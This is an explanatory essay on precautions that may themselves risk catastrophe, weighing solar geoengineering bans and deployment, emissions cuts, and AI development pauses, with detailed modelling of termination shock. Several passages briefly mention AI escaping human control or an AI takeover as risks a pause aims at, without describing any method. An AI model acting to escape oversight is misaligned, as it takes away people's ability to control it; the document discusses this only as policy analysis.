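# Catastrophic risks created by precaution itself in climate and AI policy

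## Why a precaution can carry a catastrophic risk of its own

A precaution is a measure people take against a possible serious harm before anyone has proved the harm. The danger they want to reduce is the target risk. Almost any measure also has a countervailing risk, which is a danger that the measure creates, increases or leaves unprevented. The countervailing risk of a smoke alarm or a seat belt is so small that people ignore it. In two current debates, about the climate and artificial intelligence, the countervailing risk may itself be catastrophic.

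Solar geoengineering means cooling the planet by reflecting sunlight, chiefly by putting reflective particles into the stratosphere. The target risk is dangerous warming. But the particles fall out, so someone has to keep replacing them, and the greenhouse gases stay in the air. As emissions continue, masked warming builds up, which is the warming the gases would cause without the particles. If a war or a political quarrel, for example, stopped the replacement, much of that warming would arrive quickly, which is called termination shock. The University of Amsterdam's *Precaution means non-use* (2026) lists such a rebound among the dangers of the technique, along with shifts in rainfall that models cannot reliably predict and a dependence that would bind later generations.

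A pause in AI development is a deliberate halt or slowdown in developing or deploying more capable AI. By early September 2026, US senator Bernie Sanders was calling for an immediate pause, according to Tech Times' *Bernie Sanders Wants to 'Pause AI Development NOW'* (2026). In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, made a milder request that capabilities grow more slowly so that work on preventing the risks can keep up. Those risks include losing control of AI systems and their misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism.

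Pausing AI development leaves the world's other dangers in place. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026) argues that there is no "risk-free baseline" to choose over risky AI. Without superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, 170,000 people still die every day of disease, ageing and other causes, and humanity stays exposed to threats that such a system might have reduced. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), a mathematical model of how fast to develop AI, separates two kinds of danger. A pause stops transition risk (the model's term is step hazard), which comes from moving to a more capable system, but prolongs state risk, which accumulates for as long as a situation lasts. The pause can be worthwhile if researchers learn enough about safety in the meantime, but if they learn nothing, it only adds exposure to state risk in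 proportion to its length.

In climate policy, both sides of the geoengineering debate call their own position the cautious one. *Geoengineering, the Precautionary Principle and the Search for Climate Safety* (2025) points out the irony that critics reject geoengineering as a precaution, although its proponents first proposed it as one and still do. In May 2026 the United Nations Environment Programme judged that solar geoengineering is not currently a viable response to climate change, but it described further research under global oversight as prudent. In November an international group of legal, social and natural scientists answered that precaution requires non-use, meaning no development, outdoor experiments or deployment. According to the University of Amsterdam summary, they reason that precaution ordinarily holds an activity back until evidence shows its risks are acceptable, but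 that nobody can gather this evidence safely for solar geoengineering because only full-scale deployment would reveal its effects.

Others argue that precaution should not rule out research. Parson, Buck and colleagues (2024) objected to an earlier non-use proposal, arguing that rejecting public research in advance would deprive future policymakers of knowledge and capability. CFG's *From moratorium to mandate* welcomes a European Union statement that calls for full application of the precautionary principle, but insists that a moratorium on deployment must not become a moratorium on research.

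People who start from the danger of warming past 1.5°C see the particles as the precaution, while those who start from the danger of the particles see restraint as the precaution. The non-use group argues that the particles would hide warming without addressing its cause and would make it easier to keep emitting. That may be right, but it is a claim about how governments behave, and no definition of precaution can establish it. In the AI debate, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel similarly replied to Sanders that a pause could increase the risk of an AI takeover, which Sanders wants to prevent.

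### A weak wording and a strong one

A precautionary principle is any rule under which uncertainty about a serious harm does not excuse inaction. Strong forms require restriction when such a harm is possible. Two official wordings appear in nearly every discussion of the principle.

The weak version of the precautionary principle is Principle 15 of the United Nations' *Rio Declaration on Environment and Development* (1992). It states that "lack of full scientific certainty shall not be used as a reason" for putting off cost-effective measures against environmental degradation where there are "threats of serious or irreversible damage". This rules out one reason for delay but does not require a government to act, and the words "cost-effective" let the government consider what a measure would cost.

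The strong version of the precautionary principle dates from January 1998, when 32 scientists, lawyers, treaty negotiators and activists met at Wingspread, a conference centre in Wisconsin. The Science and Environmental Health Network (SEHN), which convened the meeting, published the resulting statement in *Wingspread Conference on the Precautionary Principle* (1998). The statement calls for "precautionary measures" against any activity that threatens health or the environment, even where science has not fully established cause and effect. The threat no longer has to be serious or irreversible, and the burden of proof falls on "the proponent of an activity, rather than the public". The statement also requires an open and democratic process and an examination of "the full range of alternatives, including no action".

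People who quote the Wingspread statement often leave out its last requirement, which is to examine the full range of alternatives. Doing that properly means looking at the dangers of each alternative, including the dangers of holding back. But the statement gives no method for comparing these dangers, and it puts the burden of proof on one side.

There are many other versions of the precautionary principle. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* sorts them into rules for choosing an action, standards for weighing evidence, and procedures for reaching a decision. Whether the best-known criticism applies depends on the version.

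### Sunstein's argument that a strong principle forbids everything

That criticism comes from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, in *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (2003). Sunstein accepts weak versions of the principle, such as Rio's, as a truism that is useful against people who demand proof of harm before they will spend anything. He criticizes a strong version that calls for regulation whenever there is a possible danger to the environment or to people's health or safety, however speculative the evidence and however high the cost. The danger needs only a little scientific plausibility. This version goes further than Wingspread, whose effect, Sunstein notes, depends on exactly what the proponent of an activity has to prove.

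The argument then asks what happens when a regulator applies the same low threshold to the regulation itself.

Regulation can cause deaths by depriving people of benefits. Long premarket testing protects patients from bad medicines but also keeps good ones from them. A ban on genetically modified crops may prevent ecological harm but also keep cheaper and healthier food from people who need it. Regulation can also replace one risk with another. A country that gives up nuclear power may burn more coal. Strict limits on arsenic in drinking water can make local water systems so expensive that people dig private wells, which may contain more arsenic.

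Finally, an expensive rule may itself cause deaths by making people poorer and therefore less healthy. Sunstein cites one estimate of a death for every $7.25 million of regulatory spending and another of a death for every $15 million. On the first estimate, a $200 million rule could cause nearly thirty deaths. The size of this effect is disputed, and Sunstein does not vouch for either number. But the strong precautionary principle requires only a plausible possibility of harm, so the possibility that an expensive rule kills people counts against the rule.

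Doing nothing also carries a possible risk, which is why regulation was considered in the first place. The principle therefore forbids regulation, the absence of regulation, and every step in between. As Sunstein (2008) writes in *Precautions & nature*, the principle "bans what it simultaneously mandates". The objection is that strong precaution gives no direction at all, rather than a bad one.

This is a point of logic, and it holds against the principle as Sunstein defines it. It depends, however, on treating every plausible risk alike. Once a regulator may say that one danger is larger or likelier than another, the contradiction disappears. Sunstein accepts this and gives the example of a person who thinks the risks of global warming far exceed the risks of cutting emissions. That person can recommend cuts without contradiction, but is now weighing risks, and the distinctive principle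 has dropped out. (Sunstein later defended a narrower rule for catastrophes.)

One defence of the strong precautionary principle treats it as insurance. Most people would rather lose $20 for certain than face a 1% chance of losing $1,980, even though the average loss from the gamble is slightly smaller, at $19.80. They pay to avoid the risk of a large loss, and perhaps governments should do the same. This argument works when a precaution costs only money, but not when the precaution might itself cause a catastrophe.

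Sunstein argues that many people mistakenly think the strong principle gives guidance because they look at only some of the risks, and that five habits of mind determine which ones they see. Loss aversion makes people mind a loss more than an equal gain forgone, so they give more weight to the harm from a new drug than to the cures that never arrive without it. A belief that nature is benign leads people to see human intervention as the usual source of danger, though Sunstein cites a count for England in which only 25 of 1,265 yearly cancer deaths from ionising radiation came from human sources. Through the availability heuristic, people judge a risk by how easily examples come to mind, so demand for earthquake insurance jumps after an earthquake and fades with the memory. Probability neglect means focusing on how bad an outcome would be, with little thought for how likely it is. System neglect,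 which Sunstein considers the most common of the five, means overlooking a measure's effects beyond the problem it was supposed to solve.

These habits explain how someone could find the principle clearer than it is, but they do not show that any particular restriction is a mistake. Sunstein also grants that some biases lead to too little precaution, since officials neglect slow dangers and people tend to be unrealistically optimistic. A society with those faults might do better with a crude precautionary rule than with none, at least where the neglected risks all come from failing to take precautions.

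### Fat tails

Most of Sunstein's examples involve moderate numbers of deaths. The arsenic rule, for example, would have saved between five and 112 lives a year. Arguments about geoengineering and AI concern much larger and much less probable losses. The average or typical outcome can be a poor guide to such losses, because the risk depends on how quickly the probability falls as the loss grows.

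In a thin-tailed distribution, such as the normal distribution (the bell curve), the probability of a loss falls exponentially or faster as the loss grows. In a fat-tailed distribution it falls more slowly, roughly as a power of the loss's size, so extreme losses can dominate the average. The exponent of that power is called the tail index, and a lower index means a fatter tail. If the index is 1 or below, the expected loss is infinite unless something caps the losses.

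The economist Martin Weitzman (2011), in *Fat-Tailed Uncertainty in the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change*, showed how much the choice of probability curve matters. His example was climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide in the air. He fitted a normal curve and a fat-tailed Pareto curve so that both gave a 50% chance of at least 3°C and a 15% chance of at least 4.5°C. Above 4.5°C, the Pareto curve gives higher probabilities than the normal curve.

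| Climate sensitivity of at least | Pareto (fat tail) | Normal (thin tail) |
|---|---|---|
| 3°C | 50% | 50% |
| 4.5°C | 15% | 15% |
| 6°C | 6% | 2% |
| 10°C | 1.4% | 0.00007% |
| 12°C | 0.8% | 0.00000003% |

Warming above 10°C is 20,000 times as likely under the fat-tailed Pareto curve as under the thin-tailed normal curve. The Pareto curve here has a tail index of about 3, so each doubling of the temperature divides the chance of exceeding it by roughly eight. On the normal curve, going from 6°C to 12°C divides that chance by tens of millions.

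These numbers illustrate the concept and are not current estimates of climate sensitivity. Weitzman took the 15% from a range implied by the 2007 report of the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, and called any such curve-fitting "little more than conjectural speculation". His point was that a seemingly casual choice of curve can determine the result.

A fat tail in temperature also does not by itself imply a fat tail in losses, because the probability of an extreme and the harm it does are separate questions. One well-known economic model put the damage from 10°C of warming at 19% of world output. If the economy grows by 2% a year for two centuries, that damage leaves people 44 times as rich as today instead of 55 times, which is hardly a catastrophe. Weitzman found the damage figure unconvincing, but noted that the formula behind it was never intended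 for such temperatures. His "dismal theorem", on how fat tails can make expected losses unbounded, needs assumptions about both the probability of extremes and the harm they do.

### Three objections of different strength

A critic who calls a precaution dangerous may be making any of three claims, which are easy to confuse.

The most modest claim is that precautions have drawbacks. Sunstein's examples are enough to show this, and a defender of solar geoengineering or of an AI pause can accept it without changing position. It implies only that someone should compare the drawbacks with the benefits.

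Claiming that a precaution could itself cause a catastrophe is stronger than claiming that it does harm. Slow approval of a medicine, for example, leads to deaths without threatening civilisation. A critic making the stronger claim needs a mechanism and some idea of its probability, such as how a geoengineering programme would stop and stay stopped, or which disasters become more likely during a pause in AI development. The critic also has to compare the precaution with what people would otherwise do. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (McAleese, 2022) makes this comparison for risks to humanity's survival: delaying superintelligence tends to lower the total risk if the risk from AI is high relative to all the other risks combined, and tends to raise it if the risk from AI is relatively low.

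The most ambitious claim is that when both sides carry a risk of catastrophe, there is no direction to recommend. This extends Sunstein's argument about paralysis to extreme risks, but it holds only if nobody can rank those risks. If both options could end in disaster but one is thousands of times more likely to, the other is clearly better. Weitzman's curves suggest why ranking might be impossible, since they give the same probabilities at 3°C and 4.5°C but differ by a factor of 20,000 at a temperature far outside human experience.

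## Deciding which catastrophes to count on each side

People have to decide which dangers to count before they can rank them. A useful list separates the dangers each option reduces from those it adds. Any danger left off the list counts as zero, however large it is, and a far-fetched catastrophe can outweigh everything else if it is included.

### The risk-risk framework

The standard method comes from John Graham and Jonathan Wiener, who edited the 1995 book *Risk vs. Risk*. The terms target risk and countervailing risk come from their framework, as does co-benefit, which means a reduction in some danger other than the target. They sort countervailing risks by who is harmed and by the type of harm.

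| Type | People affected | Kind of harm | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk offset | Same | Same | Mammograms find cancers but can also cause some |
| Risk substitution | Same | Different | Oestrogen after menopause protects bones but can cause cancer |
| Risk transfer | Different | Same | Early airbags saved adults but killed some children |
| Risk transformation | Different | Different | Removing asbestos protects a building's occupants from cancer but can injure the workers |

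*Managing the Iatrogenic Risks of Risk Management* (Wiener 1998) compares regulation with medicine ("iatrogenic" means caused by treatment) and uses airbags as an example. By 1997, driver-side airbags in the United States had saved 1,500 lives and killed 19 drivers, while passenger-side airbags had saved 164 lives and killed 32 children. Wiener argues that regulators should make the gap between the risk they remove and the risk they add as wide as possible, without spending more on the analysis than it is worth. He therefore rejects both insisting on doing no harm, which would have meant banning both kinds of airbag, and ignoring side effects, which would have meant leaving both as they were.

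Sometimes a better design reduces both dangers at once, which Graham and Wiener call a risk-superior move. For airbags, that move was to use a "smart" version and seat children in the back.

*Solar Radiation Modification* (Felgenhauer, Bala and colleagues, 2022) applies the framework to solar geoengineering. Its blank template has a row for each policy option and columns for the reduction in the target risk, the costs, the co-benefits, the countervailing risks and how all of these are distributed across people. Each option has its own row because several policies may address the same danger but have different side effects.

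The benefits they list for the particles include fewer extremes of heat and rainfall, slower melting of ice, and a lower chance of crossing climate tipping points, changes that are hard to reverse once they start. The countervailing risks they list include damage to the ozone layer, acid deposition, conflict between states, a bad interaction with a volcanic eruption, and termination shock. They put the effect on governments' willingness to cut emissions in a separate group of impacts that could be good or bad.

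It is hard to know when to stop looking for a measure's effects, because there is always another one. Graham and Wiener compare them to the ripples from a stone thrown into a pond. Felgenhauer and colleagues suggest continuing the search as long as the improvement in the decision is worth more than the research and the delay. The search is much narrower for someone concerned with catastrophes, since an effect matters only if it could plausibly grow to a size comparable with the target risk.

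### What makes a ledger fair

A fair comparison includes only courses of action that people could actually take. Governments are already cutting emissions to some extent and will probably continue, so geoengineering should be credited only with the harm it could prevent from the warming that would remain. Advocates of geoengineering research sometimes compare its risks instead with those of "unmitigated climate change", a phrase that Legal Planet's *Comparing the Risks of Climate Change and Geoengineering* (2023) quotes from a book by the economist Gernot Wagner.

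Felgenhauer and colleagues quote a better-framed question from David Keith, a geoengineering researcher, comparing two possible worlds that differ only in whether geoengineering is used. In the first, emissions fall to near zero after mid-century, and the heating effect of greenhouse gases peaks in 2075 at 4 watts per square metre. In the second, geoengineering lowers the net effect to 3 watts but may add risks of its own. Keith said no one knows whether the first world is more dangerous than the second.

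The risks on both sides should also be measured against the same baseline. Wiener points out that the risk of injury to workers who remove asbestos is smaller than it looks, because most of them would otherwise be doing another job with its own accidents, and only the difference in risk counts. Both sides should also be compared over the same time horizon, since the costs of cutting emissions come mostly in the next few decades and much of the benefit comes later.

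The hardest requirement is to apply the same standard of evidence to both sides. If a bare possibility is enough to count a catastrophe on one side, it must be enough on the other.

### Manson's objection and Rendall's reply

Turner and Hartzell (2004) explain in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle* that the philosopher Neil Manson found three parts in every version of the principle: a kind of damage, a level of knowledge about whether an activity would cause it, and a remedy. In the version Manson calls the "catastrophe principle", the damage is catastrophic, and it is enough that, for all anyone knows, the activity could cause it.

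For all anyone knows, the remedy could be catastrophic too. In Manson's example, emissions cuts could conceivably cause a worldwide depression, which could bring militarist regimes to power, which could start a nuclear war. Sunstein argued against a principle that covers every harm, small or large, and a defender might hope to avoid his argument by restricting the principle to catastrophes. Manson's example shows that this restriction doesn't work.

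The objection has the same form as a well-known reply to Pascal's Wager. Pascal argued in the seventeenth century that if there is any chance that God exists, the prospect of eternal bliss makes belief the prudent bet. Critics answer that there could just as well be a different god who punishes that belief. Once any possible god counts, the same reasoning supports every religion and gives no reason to choose one over another.

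The political theorist Matthew Rendall defends precaution against this comparison in *Pascalian Wagering and Catastrophic Risk* (2017). If catastrophes were infinitely bad, any probability of one above zero would make the expected loss infinite, so cutting emissions and not cutting them would be equally bad. He argues that the loss of a habitable planet would be enormous but finite, so the choice more likely to cause it is worse.

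That works only if people can tell which probability is larger, and for most far-fetched scenarios they can't. Rendall therefore sets aside disasters that people have no more reason to expect from acting than from holding back, which he thinks is the situation for most actions. Climate change is different because there is "a well-theorized causal mechanism", with theory and observation both indicating that more greenhouse gas is more dangerous than less. Rendall thinks only a few other threats currently pass this test, including nuclear war.

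### Does the filter favour familiar dangers?

Rendall's filter applies equally to action and inaction, since there can be a mechanism by which either leads to catastrophe. It applies less evenly to old and new dangers, because theories develop through study, and people have studied the climate for far longer than they have studied AI systems more capable than themselves.

A danger can count even if it is unprecedented. Rendall cites the physicist Arthur Compton, who took seriously a chance of about three in a million that the first atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere. Nobody had ever exploded such a bomb, but people could use nuclear physics to calculate the risk. AI has no comparable theory for working out whether a very capable system would escape control.

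People can also overlook a danger because its source is familiar. Rendall considers whether television signals might attract hostile aliens, and suspects that the idea may seem absurd partly because everyone is used to television. That familiarity is no evidence that broadcasting is safe.

The philosopher Huw Price argues in *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) that the worse a possible failure is, the more improbable it has to be before anyone may ignore it. He compares AI with commercial aviation, which has roughly one serious accident per ten million flights, and takes that rate as a very crude upper limit on an acceptable risk to the human species. On this view, people who want to set aside the danger from AI have a much heavier burden of proof than those who raise it.

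Lowering the bar for evidence corrects the bias towards familiar dangers, but it creates another bias if people lower it only for catastrophes caused by AI. A pause could also end in catastrophe, for example if it left humanity without a defence against some other threat, so the same low bar has to apply to the pause. If the bar is low enough, Manson's nuclear war has to be counted again. But raising the bar can lead to what Turner and Hartzell call the threshold problem, where a principle meant for cases of scientific uncertainty can't be used in those cases because it demands too much scientific evidence.

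A workable compromise is to require reasons rather than a precedent. Anyone who proposes counting a catastrophe should be able to describe each step leading to it, give some reason to expect that step, and explain why the option being judged makes the catastrophe more likely than the alternative does. Loss of control over an AI system can meet this standard, although it has never happened on a catastrophic scale. Manson's story doesn't meet the last requirement, because severe warming could also wreck economies and bring militarists to power, and nobody has given a reason to think emissions cuts are more likely to do so. A danger that meets the standard should be counted, but how much weight it gets depends on its probability.

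### Emissions cuts and hunger

Emissions cuts do have one harm with a well-studied mechanism. They make food more expensive, because a carbon tax raises farmers' costs, and energy crops and new forests compete with food crops for land. Xia, Hasegawa and colleagues estimated this effect with six models of the world's farm economy in *Ozone pollution reduction partially offsets the negative impact of climate change mitigation* (2026).

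Their baseline is a world in which today's climate and air pollution continue. In that world the number of people at risk of hunger falls from about 720 million in 2020 to 334 million in 2050, mainly because poor countries grow richer. Policies strict enough to meet the 1.5°C target add 61 million people in 2050 (the models range from 5 to 93 million). Slower warming takes off 5 million. Another 8.4 million come off because the same policies reduce ground-level ozone, a pollutant that damages crops. That leaves a rise of about 48 million. (The press release, the National Institute for Environmental Studies' *Reduced air pollution from climate mitigation could boost crop yields* (2026), gives 56 million, or 17%, which is the figure before the ozone benefit.)

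With high emissions and little climate policy, warming and extra ozone add only 9.5 million people to the number who go hungry. So about 38 million more people go hungry in 2050 with the emissions cuts than without them.

That is a serious harm, and much of it falls on poor people in sub-Saharan Africa, but it is not the kind of catastrophe that belongs in the ledger. Even with the extra 48 million, the number at risk in 2050 would be little more than half of what it was in 2020. The policies lower the average food supply by 81 kilocalories per person per day, from a baseline of 3,240. The mechanism has no feedback that would make the harm grow, and governments have ways to reduce it. *Reducing ozone pollution can offset the food security cost of climate action*, by researchers at the International Food Policy Research Institute who took part in the study, recommends investing in farm productivity,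 cutting food waste and improving safety nets. These moves are risk-superior because they reduce hunger without giving up the emissions cuts. The models support the first step in Manson's chain, in which food prices rise, but not the later steps to depression and war.

Stopping at 2050 also understates the harm from the high-emissions path, because warming continues after that year. Campaigners on either side could make the comparison favor them by choosing the end year. Strona (2026), an ecologist at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, estimates that by 2100 climate change could drive more than a billion people into at least one severe food crisis. That figure can't be compared directly with the 48 million, because Strona counts everyone who suffers a crisis at any time this century, including people not yet born, while Xia and colleagues count the people at risk in a single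 year.

### Creating a hazard and forgoing a protection

Termination shock can happen only if someone deploys solar geoengineering. The countervailing risk of a ban is that the world goes without whatever protection geoengineering would have given. Wiener gives the everyday example of banning asbestos, which prevents cancers but also takes away an excellent lining for car brakes and so may lead to more road deaths.

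This makes no difference to the size of the loss, since a death counts the same either way, but it does affect what someone has to prove. Someone who objects to the asbestos ban must show that asbestos brakes prevent crashes and that no other lining would do as well. Similarly, anyone who counts lost protection against tipping points as a cost of banning geoengineering must show that the particles would have prevented the tipping points, which Legal Planet describes as hugely uncertain. Bostrom's case against delaying superintelligence needs the same kind of support, because the people now dying of disease count against a pause only if the AI would have saved them.

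Whether precaution creates a hazard or gives up a protection also matters for fairness and for changing course. A created hazard can fall on people who were in no danger before, such as farmers whose rains shift, and many people think it worse to impose a harm than to fail to prevent one. A government that lifts a ban or ends a pause can recover at least some of the protection it gave up, though perhaps too late for anyone harmed in the meantime. It cannot suddenly stop a large geoengineering programme without temperatures rebounding.

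There is also a risk of double counting if the cooling lost under a ban is treated both as a benefit of deployment and as a separate harm of the ban.

### McLaren's criticism

Environmentalists have long distrusted this kind of analysis. *What's the Risk in Risk?*, Esty's review of Graham and Wiener's book, reports that risk had become "a four-letter word" to many of them because they thought risk analysis held back regulation. Duncan McLaren, a climate policy researcher who once ran Friends of the Earth Scotland, has a more specific complaint.

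McLaren (2023), in *Governing Emerging Solar Geoengineering*, calls the work of Felgenhauer and colleagues the most developed attempt at a risk-risk analysis of geoengineering, and a helpful start. But McLaren objects that they compare rational, ideal geoengineering with emissions cuts as flawed as real politics makes them. They also look for ways to make geoengineering safer while treating the climate risks in each scenario as fixed. Almost any option would look good if assessed this way. McLaren wants the same standards applied to both sides, so that an analyst who includes unlikely tipping points on one side also includes termination shock on the other, and one who assumes geoengineering will be governed well assumes the same of emissions cuts.

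The criticism also concerns interactions. If the promise of geoengineering leads governments or companies to cut emissions less, more greenhouse gas builds up while the particles mask its warming, and a termination would be worse. People would also keep breathing pollution from fossil fuels. A state might even deploy the particles to keep selling oil. McLaren thinks expert assessments tend to treat weaker emissions cuts as unlikely and give political dangers too little attention because nobody can quantify them. Military analysts, who focus on worst cases, are liable to exaggerate the dangers of geoengineering.

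Some of this criticism is harsh on Felgenhauer and colleagues, who do list international conflict, termination and weaker emissions cuts, and who say that deeper cuts would reduce the need for the particles. But listing an interaction doesn't adjust the other entries for it. If weaker cuts are likely, the entry for termination shock should be larger. Rendall's filter has a similar problem. A termination shock depends on both physical and political mechanisms, but the physical ones pass the filter more easily because we understand how particles behave in the stratosphere far better than how governments behave.

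McLaren also warns against a false choice between geoengineering and the climate risks it might reduce. Better adaptation or local cooling might reduce those risks without adding the dangers of the particles.

### A ledger for four options

The ledger below uses one baseline, in which governments continue roughly their present climate policies, nobody deploys solar geoengineering, and AI development continues. It covers this century, except for the hunger estimate, which is for 2050. Against this baseline, a ban on geoengineering has an effect only if someone would otherwise have deployed it, so the entries for the ban are those for deployment with harms and benefits swapped, scaled down by the probability that deployment would have happened.

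| Option | Target risk | Hazard created | Protection forgone | Evidence for the countervailing risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rapid emissions cuts | Dangerous warming | Dearer food, with roughly 38 million more people at risk of hunger in 2050 | None of catastrophic size identified | Models agree on the direction but not the size; costly rather than catastrophic |
| Deploying solar geoengineering | Warming that emissions cuts fail to prevent | Termination shock, conflict between states, shifts in rainfall | Any emissions cuts that governments abandon because of it | Strong for the physical rebound; political causes are plausible but hard to quantify |
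| Banning solar geoengineering | The dangers of deployment | No new physical hazard | Cooling, if emissions cuts fall short | Good for cooling in general; very uncertain for tipping points |
| Pausing AI | Loss of control of AI, and its misuse | Overhang: unused computing power or methods that could make later progress abrupt | Help from advanced AI against disease and other threats | Mechanisms that people can state and argue about, but no past catastrophe to check them against |

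## How fast the planet would warm if solar geoengineering stopped

If people stopped replacing the particles in the stratosphere, those already there would fall out within one to two years. Much of the carbon dioxide that people add to the air stays there for centuries, so the planet would warm towards the temperature it would have had without the particles.

Evidence for how long the particles would last comes from volcanoes. After a large eruption, the amount of material in the stratosphere falls by roughly 63% a year, according to *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering* (Parker and Irvine, 2018). At that rate, 92% of the particles would still be aloft a month after the last flight, and losing half of them would take more than eight months.

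Warming would also rebound if the world stopped removing methane or carbon dioxide from the air, but more slowly. *Atmospheric Methane Removal as a Third Climate Intervention* (Tanaka, Xiong and colleagues, 2026) compares both methods with solar geoengineering in a simple climate model. All three start in 2040, have the same effect on the planet's energy balance, and are phased out over five years beginning in 2050, 2060 or 2070. Warming rebounds fastest when solar geoengineering ends. Ending methane removal also brings back all the avoided warming, but less abruptly, because methane takes about a decade to build up again. Ending carbon dioxide removal brings back only part of the avoided warming, because the paper assumes that the gas already removed stays out of the air permanently.

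### A worked example of masked warming

The size of the rebound depends on how much warming the particles are masking, which can be much less than the total warming from greenhouse gases. Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *The Geoengineering Put*, an economic model of geoengineering, call the masked part "ecological debt". They calculate it with a simplified formula:

T = 2.3 × log2(CO2 / 280)

Here T is the warming in degrees Celsius since preindustrial times without any particles, CO2 is the carbon dioxide concentration in parts per million (ppm), and 280 ppm is its preindustrial level. In this formula, each doubling of the concentration adds 2.3°C. At 427 ppm, which they use as the present level, the formula gives 1.4°C.

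Suppose a programme limits warming to 1.5°C. The formula gives that much warming at about 440 ppm, so no particles are needed below that concentration. At 560 ppm, twice the preindustrial level, the planet would have warmed by 2.3°C without the particles, so they are masking 0.8°C. At 700 ppm it would have warmed by 3.0°C, so they are masking 1.5°C.

| CO2 (ppm) | Warming without particles | Masked if held at 1.5°C | Masked if held at 2°C |
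|---|---|---|---|
| 440 | 1.5°C | 0 | 0 |
| 560 | 2.3°C | 0.8°C | 0.3°C |
| 700 | 3.0°C | 1.5°C | 1.0°C |
| 800 | 3.5°C | 2.0°C | 1.5°C |

Between 560 and 700 ppm, the temperature in this world would stay the same while the masked warming almost doubled. A world at 700 ppm that never used particles would be much hotter, but it would have no termination shock. The table also shows that emitting less, or accepting a warmer target and masking less, would limit the shock.

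Stopping a small enough programme cannot cause a termination shock. Parker and Irvine count a rebound as a termination shock only if it adds at least a few tenths of a degree per decade, and they note that this would come on top of any warming already under way. The planet warms by at most about 0.2°C per decade in an optimistic scenario of emissions cuts, and by about 0.5°C in a very high-emissions one. Roughly half of the eventual warming from a sudden change arrives within ten years, so a stop would add more than 0.2°C per decade only if the particles were masking more than about 0.4°C. In the example with a 1.5°C target, the masking reaches that level a little below 500 ppm.

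### The ocean's delay

The formula gives one temperature for each concentration, so it implies that the planet would reach its new temperature as soon as the particles were gone. Hartzmark and Shue acknowledge that they left out the ocean, which absorbs heat and delays warming. Land and the upper ocean respond within years, but the deep ocean takes centuries.

Parker and Irvine collect estimates of this delay from models in which the planet's energy balance changes suddenly. About 7% of the eventual warming occurs within a month, a quarter within a year, half within a decade, and three quarters within a century. If the geoengineering used particles, warming would start even more slowly, because the energy balance would take a year or two to change.

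Those percentages can make the rebound look slower than it would be. They refer to the warming that would remain after the ocean had fully caught up, but a world that had never used particles would not have caught up either, so the temperature has less far to go to reach that world's level and gets there sooner. *The impact of abrupt suspension of solar radiation management* (Jones, Haywood and colleagues, 2013) reports simulations in which the gap to that level shrinks to about 37% of its original size in 6.3 years on average, which means that about 80% of it closes in ten years. In the example, the temperature would rebound by about 0.6°C in the first decade after a stop at 560 ppm, and by about 1.2°C after a stop at 700 ppm. These figures are rough, but more realistic than an instant jump.

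### Simulations of a permanent stop

In 2007 the climate scientists Damon Matthews and Ken Caldeira published a geoengineering simulation that Caldeira told Scientific American was, to his knowledge, the first to run through time over a century. They let emissions rise while some kind of sunshade cooled the Earth to its preindustrial temperature, and then made the sunshade fail. Mongabay's *Geoengineering Earth’s climate could stop global warming but carries big risks* (2007) reports that the planet then warmed at up to 20 times the actual rate at the time. That rate was around 0.2°C per decade, so the simulated warming was as fast as 4°C per decade. It was partly driven by extra carbon that plants and soils had stored while the planet was cool and released quickly as it warmed.

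Jones and colleagues found a smaller multiple with a larger set of models. Eleven modelling groups ran the same experiment as part of the Geoengineering Model Intercomparison Project (GeoMIP). Carbon dioxide rose by 1% a year from its preindustrial level, and the modellers dimmed the sun just enough to offset it. After 50 years, when the concentration had reached about 460 ppm and the dimming was masking about 1.2°C of warming, they restored the sun to full strength at once and ran the models for another 20 years.

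Every model warmed rapidly in the first decade after the dimming stopped, by an average of a little over 1°C. This was on average 4.1 times as fast as in the same models with rising carbon dioxide and no dimming, with a range of 2.4 to 7.0 times across models.

The two multiples, 20 and 4.1, differ partly because they use different baselines. Matthews and Caldeira compared their result with the actual rate of warming at the time, while Jones and colleagues used a faster, artificial rate. The geoengineering that Matthews and Caldeira simulated also masked far more warming. Jones and colleagues set the path of atmospheric carbon dioxide in advance, so any carbon released by plants and soils could not speed up the warming in their experiment.

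All the models show global rainfall increasing faster after geoengineering stops, and all five with usable sea-ice data show the Arctic losing ice faster. The Arctic warms by about 2.4°C in the decade after the stop, compared with 0.7°C per decade without geoengineering. Regional rainfall results vary much more between models, although most show drying around the Caribbean, the Mediterranean and northern South America. Results also differ for the growth of the world's land plants. Of ten models, five show no significant change in the trend, four show slower growth and one shows faster growth.

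Restoring full sunlight at once is a more abrupt change than letting particles fall out of the atmosphere, but it made little difference in the one model where Jones and colleagues could compare the two. The gap took 6.4 years to shrink to 37% of its initial size when sunlight was restored and 8.3 years when particles fell out. Assuming that the stop is permanent is a larger simplification. Parker and Irvine note that most studies do this, usually while also assuming very high emissions and enough geoengineering to halt all further warming. These assumptions are a sensible way to get a clear signal from a climate model, but a poor basis for judging risk, because a real programme might mask less warming, restart after a break, or end gradually.

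### Interruptions and gradual endings

A one-year break in geoengineering has much milder effects than a permanent stop. In *Emulating inconsistencies in stratospheric aerosol injection*, Farley, MacMartin and colleagues (2024) simulated both, along with a two-year break and a ten-year phase-out. They used the results to build an emulator, a fast approximation of the full climate model, and tried it on other kinds of interruption.

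SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026) gives the example of a programme that starts in 2035 and holds warming at 1.5°C. If the programme stops for good after some decades, the temperature rises over about ten years towards the level it would have reached without the programme. If it stops for one year and restarts, the planet loses about 20% of the cooling and soon regains it. Parker and Irvine likewise conclude that restoring the particles within a few months would prevent any appreciable warming.

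This grace period is limited even for a modest programme. Reflective's *Physical Impacts of Deployment Interruption* uses the same emulator to model a programme that has run for ten years and cools the planet by 0.5°C. Two years after it stops, about 0.2°C of that cooling has gone. A young programme loses a large share of its cooling early because it has mostly cooled the land and the upper ocean, which also warm up again fastest.

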